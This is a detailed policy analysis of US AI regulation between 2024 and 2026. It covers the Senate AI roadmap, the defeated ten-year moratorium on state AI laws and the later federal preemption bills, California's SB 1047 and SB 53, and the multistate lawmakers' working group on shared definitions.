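In May 2024 the four senators in the Senate AI Working Group published *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. It describes the forums as a way to "effectively identify consensus areas" and credits more than 150 experts. Its most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. On most other subjects, the senators encouraged committees to consider legislation without saying what it should require.

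The AI Now Institute and other civil society groups responded with what they called a shadow report. They argued that the senators had adopted the industry's priorities and put off the question of rules, and they set out their own agenda on civil rights, workers, personal data, the environment and the market power of large technology firms. These groups could agree on what they wanted, but they mostly came from the AI ethics side of the debate, and unlike the European groups they had no bill to amend.

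Arnold and Toner were also unimpressed, writing in August 2024 that the forums had produced few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI, which they called perennially popular with industry. They blamed lobbyists, who had recovered from their surprise at ChatGPT, and the feud between the two camps. Both camps had an opponent in Andreessen, whose manifesto had listed "existential risk" and "tech ethics" together as enemies.

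Arnold and Toner first proposed building up expertise inside the government. Officials who investigate biased hiring software and those who investigate dangerous models both need staff who understand AI, and without them companies can outpace or manipulate the officials. The agencies carrying out President Biden's AI order were short of both money and such staff. Arnold and Toner wanted higher public salaries and quicker hiring for federal agencies, state regulators and congressional offices. They also wanted more research into measuring what AI systems can do, because companies could pick the test results that flattered them.

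This is probably the easiest thing for the two camps to agree on, because it leaves open what the new staff would do. That also makes it a weak test of whether they can cooperate. A better test is their suggestion that the government buy certain AI systems only after an independent auditor certifies them, since someone would have to write down what the auditor checks.

Hardly any of the roadmap became law. By the time that Congress ended in January 2025, it had not passed the $32 billion a year, a general privacy law, or the ban on deceptive AI in election campaigns, a subject Schumer had called one of his highest priorities. The closest thing to a success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them. The roadmap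 had encouraged Congress to consider legislation on this subject, but the act's main sponsors, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were not among the roadmap's four authors, and victims had campaigned for the act independently.

The method was not the only cause. 2024 was an election year, many Republicans preferred not to regulate AI, and their party won the Senate that November. Still, the forums had given a willing majority leader a year to find an agreement specific enough to pass, and he did not find one.

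### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to their main budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. It exempted some laws, such as those that make AI easier to deploy. No federal AI law existed to replace the state ones. Supporters said companies couldn't follow fifty sets of rules. They had some grounds for concern, because states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade association's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

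The opponents had very little else in common:

- Consumer and civil rights groups wanted to keep state protection against harm that was already happening. The signers of a letter published by NCLC (2025), the National Consumer Law Center, cited reports about fake pornography, biased medical diagnoses, and chatbots that had sexual conversations with children.
- Parents' and child safety groups wanted to protect state laws on chatbots and social media.
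- Unions wanted states to be able to limit surveillance and automated decisions at work.
- Musicians wanted to save Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects their voices from imitation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, took up their cause.
- AI safety groups such as Encode AI expected the first rules on the most capable models to come from states like California and New York.
- Conservative populists around Steve Bannon saw a gift to Silicon Valley. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' authority, and 40 attorneys general from both parties wanted to go on enforcing their own laws.

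Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also opposed the moratorium, calling it too blunt. He wanted a federal standard that required companies to be open about their testing.

The signers of the consumer letter admitted that their alliance was narrow, writing that they would "undoubtedly disagree" on other provisions of the budget bill. Their agreement was almost what Sunstein describes as an incompletely theorized agreement, except that they had agreed on a single deletion.

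Cruz, who chaired the Senate's Commerce Committee, tied the ban to federal broadband money to get it past the Senate's rules for budget bills. At the end of June he and Blackburn agreed on a shorter, five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. The deal might have won over the musicians and some of the parents, but child safety groups and populists said the exceptions were too weak, and Blackburn abandoned it after about a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

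### Why it is easier to stop a bill than to write one

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, thought the fight had created solidarity between people who hadn't worked together before. But agreeing on what they wanted was harder. In remarks reproduced by the institute, she added, "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

Opponents of a clause only have to agree to reject it. A teacher and a songwriter can do that without discovering that they mean different things by "AI", and without defining a harm, choosing a regulator or setting a fine. Someone drafting a law has to do all three, and each choice can give an ally a reason to leave. The American system also favours opponents, since a bill fails if either chamber rejects it, and usually if the president does.

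Opposing this clause also committed the groups to the position that states should stay free to regulate AI. This suited a broad alliance, because its members could seek different laws in different states. Parents could ask Utah for rules on chatbots while AI safety groups asked California for rules on frontier models, and the groups could put off deciding among themselves which laws mattered most.

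The senators agreed less than the 99 votes suggest. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once it was clear that he had lost. Senators who opposed any preemption voted the same way as those who wanted a better version of it, and proposals for preemption returned within months.

### Preemption after the vote

In November 2025 Republican leaders considered adding a new ban to the annual defence bill, and the White House was preparing an executive order. The office of Representative Matsui, a California Democrat, opposed both in a letter (2025) and cited her state's new law on frontier models as a common-sense framework. The defence bill passed without a ban.

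Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make keeping one expensive. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that the president had no power to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, proposed to treat some state AI laws as invalid where they conflict with federal rules. EPIC said the agency had no such power either.

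Meanwhile, a rival coalition formed around Americans for Prosperity, a free-market campaign group, and asked Congress for targeted, temporary preemption. Alliance for the Future, a member of the coalition, argued in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that early state laws might harden into national standards before Congress had thought the matter through, and that small firms would struggle with conflicting rules that large firms could afford to follow. A short pause, it said, would give Congress time to design something durable.

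Taken by itself, this is a fair argument for agreeing before legislating. But waiting would leave the people whom state laws protect worse off, while companies would benefit. The argument also depends on Congress using the time to agree on a law. If the states stopped legislating, companies would have less reason to want a federal law, and Congress had already spent a year on consensus-building without passing one.

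In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By May the Democrat Lori Trahan, who had helped to defeat the moratorium, was negotiating with the Republican Jay Obernolte, a leading supporter of preemption. Her former allies immediately wrote to tell her to walk away from the talks. Tech Oversight (2026) published the letter, whose nearly 50 signers included the American Federation of Teachers, Greenpeace USA, the Society of Composers & Lyricists, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute.

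The Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have frozen state regulation of AI development for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report accidents and undergo audits, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal" in Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group complained the draft did too little about advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

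Common Cause Massachusetts, a disability rights centre and local activists in Trahan's own state also asked her to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). So did 203 lawmakers from 42 states, who expected technology companies to use the freeze in court against other state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own AI bill died after the White House wrote to the state senate opposing it.

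### The opponents divide

Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the draft in seven weeks and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It applies only to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their rules for minors, for organisations that use AI, and for their own purchases of it. These exceptions were wider than those Cruz had offered Blackburn a year earlier, and this time the bill also placed real duties on companies.

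Some opponents changed their minds. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had signed the May letter, called the new bill "very much a step in the right direction" in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Lori Trahan's office that collects praise for the bill. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft because it locked states out, now called the bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, another release from her office. Both releases come from the bill's sponsor, but Calvin and several others quoted in the first one also mention flaws they want fixed.

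The content of the bill may explain why none of the nine groups quoted in July was a union or civil rights organisation. AI safety groups would get the audits and mandatory incident reports they had asked for. The teachers, composers and parents would keep most of their state laws but gain little at federal level. Some of them probably also worried that a narrow preemption would make a wider one easier to pass later.

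AI safety groups didn't all agree on the FRONTIER Act. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the bill in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The bill would override state laws immediately, but the system of private auditors meant to replace them would take years to build. The June draft's freeze would have ended after three years, while the new preemption had no end date. Carson also feared that loose drafting might block state laws that protect patients and consumers, and he noted that employees would have no way to report violations.

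People could oppose the moratorium in 2025 without having an opinion on how long it takes to train auditors. A year later, that question was one of the main disagreements among people who wanted roughly the same law.

### The state of play in December 2026

The opponents of preemption never wrote a federal bill together. The closest they came to agreement was on how federal and state law should fit together. In the May letter to Trahan, they offered to help write a "federal baseline" that left the states alone. Public Citizen asked for strong national protections as a "regulatory floor", meaning that Congress would set minimum duties and any state could go further. But the groups hadn't agreed on what the minimum should be. The 20 organisations behind the September letter to the Senate did agree on minimum demands, but these didn't include chatbot rules for children.

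After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan adopted a federal floor. On 19 November her office released a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws and let more protective ones stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

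That would please many of her critics, but it could keep her bill from passing. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Some Republicans, like Fiefia and Roy, dislike preemption too. But the companies were willing to accept a federal law mainly because it would replace the state laws, and a floor would add to them instead. The industry group CCIA estimates that the federal government would gain about $600 billion through 2035 from full preemption, though nearly all of that is tax revenue that the group predicts from faster use of AI.

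A federal floor also brings back a disagreement that the alliance of 2025 could ignore. If federal law required developers to report catastrophic incidents confidentially within a week, and a state required public reports of discrimination within a month, a court would have to decide whether the state's law was "more protective". A civil rights lawyer would say yes, and an AI safety researcher might say that it protects people from a different harm.

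At a public debate on 1 December, Fiefia, Butler and Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, all wanted more oversight of AI but disagreed about preemption. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but doubted that it would be comprehensive. On the same day, Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee on AI. Schumer hadn't said whether he wanted one.

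## California: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a second bill

In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill on the most capable AI models, SB 1047, which Congress had not done. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and asked three scholars to lead a study of what the state should do instead. They published their report in June 2025. On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a second bill on the subject by the same senator.

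California comes closer than any other case to a before-and-after test of seeking agreement before writing laws. The two bills had the same author, the same governor and two of the same three sponsoring groups, and experts tried to settle the facts in between. The comparison is far from perfect, because those experts weren't the groups that had fought over SB 1047, and national politics changed a great deal during that year.

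### The first bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 with three sponsors. Most of the bill's ideas came from AI safety, but not all of the sponsors were AI safety groups. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the campaigning arm of the organisation behind the one-sentence statement on extinction; Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality.

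The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

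The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it from theft, be able to shut down every copy under the developer's control, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it inside the company. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

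The attorney general could sue. If a violation caused harm or an imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus any damages.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the computing threshold. The bill reserved seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but none for unions, consumer groups or civil rights groups.

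### Who supported it and who didn't

The people who signed the extinction statement in 2023 shared a concern, but they disagreed about SB 1047, a bill that included penalties. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Sam Altman had also signed the statement, but his company, OpenAI, opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate these risks. Google and Meta objected too. Fortune (2024) reported frantic resistance, some of it from companies and AI leaders who had previously called for regulation.

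Researchers also disagreed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote that the bill would hurt universities, small firms and developers who share their models openly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also criticized it, and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill. SEIU California, a service workers' union, and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, also backed it.

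Wiener did negotiate over SB 1047. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin credits the last major changes to "productive conversations" with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener gave up a proposed new agency, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for many of these changes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. SB 1047's sponsors consulted people about a draft, while the experts of 2025 started from general questions.

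The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told legislators in a *Floor Alert* (2024) that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could repair the bill, and called for a national approach. The Assembly passed the bill anyway, by 41 votes to 9 in the count that Ghaffary (2024) reported that evening.

### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe. He rejected the argument that the state should leave national security risks to Washington, and thought a California-only law might well be justified, especially if Congress did nothing. He had three objections:

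- The bill picked out models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so the public could feel safer than it was.
- The bill ignored how people used a model. It would have applied strict standards to a large system doing something trivial, whether or not the system handled sensitive data or made important decisions.
- The bill lacked a basis in evidence about where AI's capabilities were heading.

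Only the last of these is a request for more study. The other two are about the bill's design, and Wiener could have tried to meet them by redrafting. The second is close to the view of AI ethics researchers, who care about where a system is used and whom it affects. Newsom may have had other reasons that he didn't write down. The companies that disliked the bill are among the state's most important, and he began his argument by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI firms.

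In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors called the veto a setback for responsible AI development.

### The working group

Newsom assigned the study to Li, to Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the state's supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li was an odd choice for a neutral role because she had campaigned against SB 1047, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which fought the bill, had invested in her start-up.

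*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists 23 contributors, almost all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie. They included Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for exposing bias in facial recognition, and Dawn Song, a computer security specialist, so the team had people from both sides of the divide between AI ethics and AI safety. None of the contributors represented a company, union, parents' group or church.

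The group published a draft in March 2025. The 24 outside reviewers included Bengio, who had supported SB 1047; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts many predictions of catastrophe; and Helen Toner, who the year before had urged the two camps to seize common ground. Anyone else could respond through an online form. More than 60 responses arrived, with at least a quarter each from academics, businesses and civil society. The group summarised these comments without naming anyone, so outsiders can't tell who asked for what.

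Some commenters were confused by "frontier AI", "foundation models" and "artificial general intelligence", which the draft had used as related terms. Others asked for precise definitions of "incident" and "harm". The final report explains the first three terms better than it defines the other two. It recommends that any reporting system define its incidents clearly, but leaves the definition to lawmakers.

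The group also limited its subject. It read Newsom's request as mainly about the most capable models, and left out the environmental effects of data centres, much of the misuse of AI, and jobs, so a union that wanted to discuss scheduling software had nothing to negotiate over.

### What the experts concluded

Newsom had asked for a law based on evidence and science. The experts replied that evidence includes modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, as well as harm that has already happened. They pointed out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage.

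The experts adopted a distinction from an international survey of AI risks led by Bengio. Evidence is already clear for scams, fake sexual images, biased decisions, unreliable answers and lost privacy. It is unclear but growing for hacking, biological attacks, loss of control and large-scale job losses. The experts added that evidence for this second group had grown between their draft and final reports, and cited the companies' own tests. OpenAI, for example, had reported in April that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

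Lawmakers may act too late if they wait for proof, or choose the wrong rule if they act early. The experts proposed rules that would produce evidence, such as requirements to publish information and report incidents.

An academic index scored 14 large developers on openness. On average, they scored 34 percent for openness about training data, 31 percent about how they reduce risks, and 15 percent about their models' effects on society. The experts wanted more disclosure about data sources, safety, security, testing before release, and effects after release. They also warned that disclosure alone doesn't compensate anyone or prevent harm, and that some people see it as a substitute for stronger action.

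The experts called outside assessment essential because companies cannot find every flaw in their own products and may not want to. They cited tobacco and oil firms, which had known more about the dangers of their products than they admitted. Some commenters objected that AI companies had been far more forthcoming. The experts' recommendation was fairly mild, with legal protection for independent researchers, whom companies can currently ban for testing their models, but no compulsory audit.

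The experts recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them too. The list of reportable events would start short, so that officials weren't overwhelmed, and grow as they learned. Reports would go to agencies that already had authority over the subject, such as health or transport.

The experts advised against using computing power as the only test of which developers a law covers, because it predicts risk poorly. They also advised against using general measures of company size, which can miss a small firm with a powerful model.

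Of the five depths of agreement, they had reached shared principles and some outlines of policy. They declined to argue for or against any bill.

### SB 53 compared with SB 1047

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the experts published anything. The early version kept only the two least disputed parts of SB 1047: protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed that version by 37 votes to 0 in May. In July, after the experts' final report, Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

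The table compares the two bills, using the copy of SB 53 kept by AGORA, with the experts' advice between them.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | Experts' advice | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models that took over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Don't rely on computing power alone or on general company size | Same computing threshold, with most duties only for firms with revenue above $500 million |
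| Safety plan | Write it before training, follow it, publish a redacted copy | Publish safety and security practices | Large firms write, follow and publish one |
| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk; ability to shut down | None on release bans | No ban; large firms publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | Protect independent testers; build up outside assessment | Large firms disclose how far outsiders took part |
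| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, optional for users, narrow at first | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, some contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider covering contractors, and risks that break no law | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of training's computing cost, then 30 percent | None proposed | $1 million per violation |
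| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | Use existing powers where possible | None |

In a letter included in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for senators, the sponsors traced four parts of the bill to the experts: published safety plans, published test results, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature cited the working group in the bill's opening findings, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concluded that the law adopts key elements of the report. The law also requires large developers to send the state, about every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, which fits the experts' concern about what happens inside companies.

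SB 53 also goes against the experts' advice, or stops short of it, in several places. It determines who is covered mainly by computing power and then by company revenue, though the experts had cautioned against relying on either. A small firm that trains a very capable model with less computing power is not covered at all. The legislature admitted in its findings that such models might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that it might need to legislate again. SB 53 gives independent testers no legal protection. It also requires nothing on data sources or effects after release, the two subjects that matter most to AI ethics researchers, artists and unions, although another California law already covers training data.

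The narrower definition of an incident follows the advice to start small. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, which is too late for an early warning.

Enforcement changed the most. The attorney general can fine a large company that breaks its own safety plan, but the company writes the plan. The plan must cover certain topics, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and who reviews release decisions. The company can set those thresholds at any level, so it can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less.

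### Who changed position

Newsom, who had vetoed the first bill, signed the second, SB 53. He called the new law a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum reports, and pointed to the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. The three leaders of the working group, including Li, a leading critic of the first bill, said that SB 53 moved the state towards the principles in their report.

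Anthropic went from lukewarm support for SB 1047 to a public endorsement of SB 53, though it still preferred a federal law. In 2024 it had asked Wiener to narrow what the state could enforce before any harm occurred, so the legislation had probably changed more than the company's position. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked Newsom in August 2025 to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of imposing separate state duties. It got part of what it asked for, because SB 53 lets California recognise an equivalent federal reporting rule. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed that provision, and Meta called the law a positive step.

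The trade associations' positions hardly changed. The Senate analysis lists eight opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet. It lists no large AI company as a supporter or an opponent. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, objected that an earlier draft selected models by their training cost rather than by their capabilities and how people use them. Newsom had made the same complaint about SB 1047, and it still largely applies to the law he signed.

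The 48 listed supporters of SB 53 include groups from outside the AI safety movement. Among them are the California Federation of Labor Unions, an ironworkers' council, Common Sense Media, the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity Action, alongside the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The Transparency Coalition, which wants more openness about AI, also supported the bill. Its *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had called the experts' work a positive step. Few of the supporters are organisations that mainly fight discrimination, and the bill offered such organisations little.

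### Did the report make the difference?

The simplest rival explanation is that SB 53 required much less than the vetoed bill. It has no release ban, compulsory audit, shutdown duty or new regulator, and its penalties are far smaller. Its sponsors told senators that its requirements were "minimal" compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. A governor who disliked "stringent standards" could have signed such a bill without any study.

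This explanation is strong, but the order of events complicates it. Wiener had already narrowed his proposal to whistleblower protections and a computing cluster before the experts finished, and the duties to publish and report were added afterwards. So the report probably made the second bill stronger, though still weaker than SB 1047. The additions also lost the bill some support. The Senate had approved the narrow version unanimously but passed the final one by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

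National politics had changed too. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Biden's order on AI was in force and a federal institute was writing safety guidance, which Newsom cited as work in progress. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The experts published their report while Congress was debating the ten-year ban on state AI laws, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted at the time, and the Senate removed the ban two weeks later. By September Newsom could present a state law as filling a gap, and he was also one of Trump's most prominent opponents. This helps explain why he signed a law, but it explains much less about the form the law took.

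The industry more likely had little left to gain from fighting this particular bill than had grown tired of fighting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had just signed the European code of practice, with duties similar to SB 53's and in places heavier. One set of state rules also had some appeal, and SB 53 overrides new local rules on the same subject, so Los Angeles couldn't add its own. Fatigue is a third possible explanation, but it doesn't fit well, because the trade associations kept up their opposition, and in August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president and Meta all put money into new political groups to influence AI policy.

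These explanations overlap. The experts recommended disclosure, which made lighter duties easier to defend, so "the report worked" and "the duties were weaker" may partly be the same explanation. Two bills aren't enough to separate them. That would have required sending Newsom the text of SB 53 in 2024, or the text of SB 1047 after the report. New York is a rough comparison, because its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar law, in June 2025 without commissioning a study like California's. A report doesn't seem to be necessary for a law of this kind.

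The legislature had passed both bills comfortably, so only the governor still had to be persuaded. Newsom had commissioned the report and would have found it awkward to veto a bill that cited it. This political effect did not require agreement between the groups that had opposed each other in 2024, and the main business lobbies still sent letters opposing the second bill. The case is therefore better evidence that trusted experts can give a hesitant politician a reason to act than that discussion reconciles opponents.

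Whether the year's delay was worthwhile depends on what SB 1047 would have achieved. Its release ban and shutdown duty could have applied from January 2025, and its audits from January 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Wiener's side got a law that the governor signed, but a year later and without most of the binding limits.

### Independent auditing in 2026

Compulsory audits fitted the experts' reasoning better than any other part of SB 1047 that was left out of SB 53. Commenters on the experts' draft had cautioned that outside evaluation of AI was immature and lacked agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to the models. California's 2026 follow-up measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, are about the auditors themselves.

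Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 813, and Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, campaigned for it. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would have given companies a reason to accept outside inspection. In exchange for safer products, injured people would have lost some of their legal leverage, which would be hard to accept for the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot.

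Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic Assembly member who has also worked on laws against biased automated decisions, introduced AB 1405. The bill originally proposed a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and a way for people to report misconduct. A register could be useful to both camps, because the same rules could apply to auditors of hiring software and of frontier models. As introduced, neither measure would have required a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

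## State lawmakers' shared definitions and Colorado's AI law

While California's experts were advising their governor, lawmakers from most other states were trying to agree on common wording before they filed their own AI bills. Colorado used some of that wording in a 2024 law before its businesses, unions and consumer groups had agreed on what it should mean, and spent the next two years negotiating.

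### A group that wanted the same words

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, helped write his state's 2022 data privacy law. While working on it, he compared notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Colorado state senator with a similar bill. *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Maroney concluded lawmakers would write better AI laws together and companies could comply more easily if those laws shared definitions. He said in Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers* that technology companies had told legislators "loud and clear" that they disliked a patchwork of state laws.

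In August 2023, at a national meeting of state legislators, he and others announced a task force to develop bills with "unified language", as Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* reported. More than 60 lawmakers began meeting that September. A year later, the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group had over 200 members from at least 45 states.

The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank that gets most of its money from companies, convened the group. Its *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group* describes the method. Open sessions with outside experts alternated with closed ones for lawmakers and their staff. Everyone followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A steering committee of seven Democrats, three Republicans and an official from California's privacy agency chose the topics. Companies, unions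 and campaigners could attend only as invited speakers.

The forum described a more modest aim than Maroney's. It wanted lawmakers to reach a "shared understanding" and said the group would not advance specific policies, although members could publish their own model bills. Some of the group's leaders were drafting legal text while the group as a whole had agreed on much less. In an open letter that the IAPP published in December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states named three shared beliefs: state AI policy should start from strong privacy laws, people should know when AI is making a consequential decision about them, and humans should be able to oversee important systems. The letter mentioned Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination as an example of recent legislation, not as a shared belief.

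On 27 January 2025 the group heard testimony on three drafts: a new Connecticut bill, a Texas bill and a model for other states. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) complains that most witnesses came from industry and suggested ways to weaken the drafts. The federation also testified, along with Consumer Reports, EPIC and the AFL-CIO, and pointed out loopholes.

Bethany Abbate, an industry witness from the Software & Information Industry Association, wanted common definitions, as Maroney did. In *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, Abbate (2025) asked for clear and uniform definitions of "developer", "deployer", "high-risk AI system" and "consequential decision", and objected to Texas adding a "distributor" category. But she wanted narrower definitions than those in the drafts. She said "algorithmic discrimination" should cover only measurable harm, and that the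 long list of education decisions might deter schools from using tutoring software. The consumer groups thought the drafts already allowed too much. Both sides could support the idea of common definitions while disagreeing about what they should cover.

### The convenor withdraws

Four weeks later the Future of Privacy Forum stopped coordinating the group. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, explained why in a statement reproduced by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Opponents of state AI laws had accused the forum of bringing European-style regulation to America. Polonetsky denied this, agreed with Vice President Vance that the European model would not work in the United States, and said that no government grant had paid for the group. He still thought the group had helped lawmakers find common ground and avoid conflicting laws, but he did not want misperceptions about it to damage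 the forum's reputation for neutrality.

That didn't satisfy Senator Ted Cruz, who would soon champion the federal moratorium. In a letter of 7 April (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he asked whether the withdrawal was connected to the new administration's orders against "equity-related" grants. He also complained that the forum had named only the steering committee, and asked for a list of its AI meetings with every participant's name. The forum could hardly have supplied that list without breaking its promise of confidentiality. Secrecy had probably helped Republicans and Democrats speak frankly, but it also made the group easy to attack.

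The lawmakers' group was still active in May 2025, when members were seeking Republican signatures on a letter against the moratorium, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025). In September, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy opened a State AI Policy Forum, which was also invitation-only and held under the Chatham House Rule. Pluribus News' *State lawmakers convene to tackle AI policy challenges* describes it as a fresh start for legislators. The forum is the closest thing to a successor, although Princeton doesn't call it one, and its goals are more modest. Kshirsagar's *The State AI Policy Forum* (2025) promises "knowledge building rather than outcomes" and mentions neither common definitions nor model bills.

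### One definition in three states

The most important term in the lawmakers' drafts was "high-risk AI system", because most of the duties applied only to such systems. A system was high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" about someone or was a "substantial factor" in making one.

Colorado's 2024 law defines a consequential decision as one that significantly affects whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. AI output is a substantial factor if it assists in the decision and could change the result. Colorado modelled its law on Maroney's Connecticut bill of the same year. Virginia's bill, sponsored by Michelle Lopes Maldonado, another member of the steering committee, used the same terms but covered fewer systems.

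| Text | When software is covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut bills, 2024 and 2025 | It makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | Passed the Senate twice, never reached a House vote |
| Colorado act, 2024 | The same | Signed, postponed, then replaced before its duties applied |
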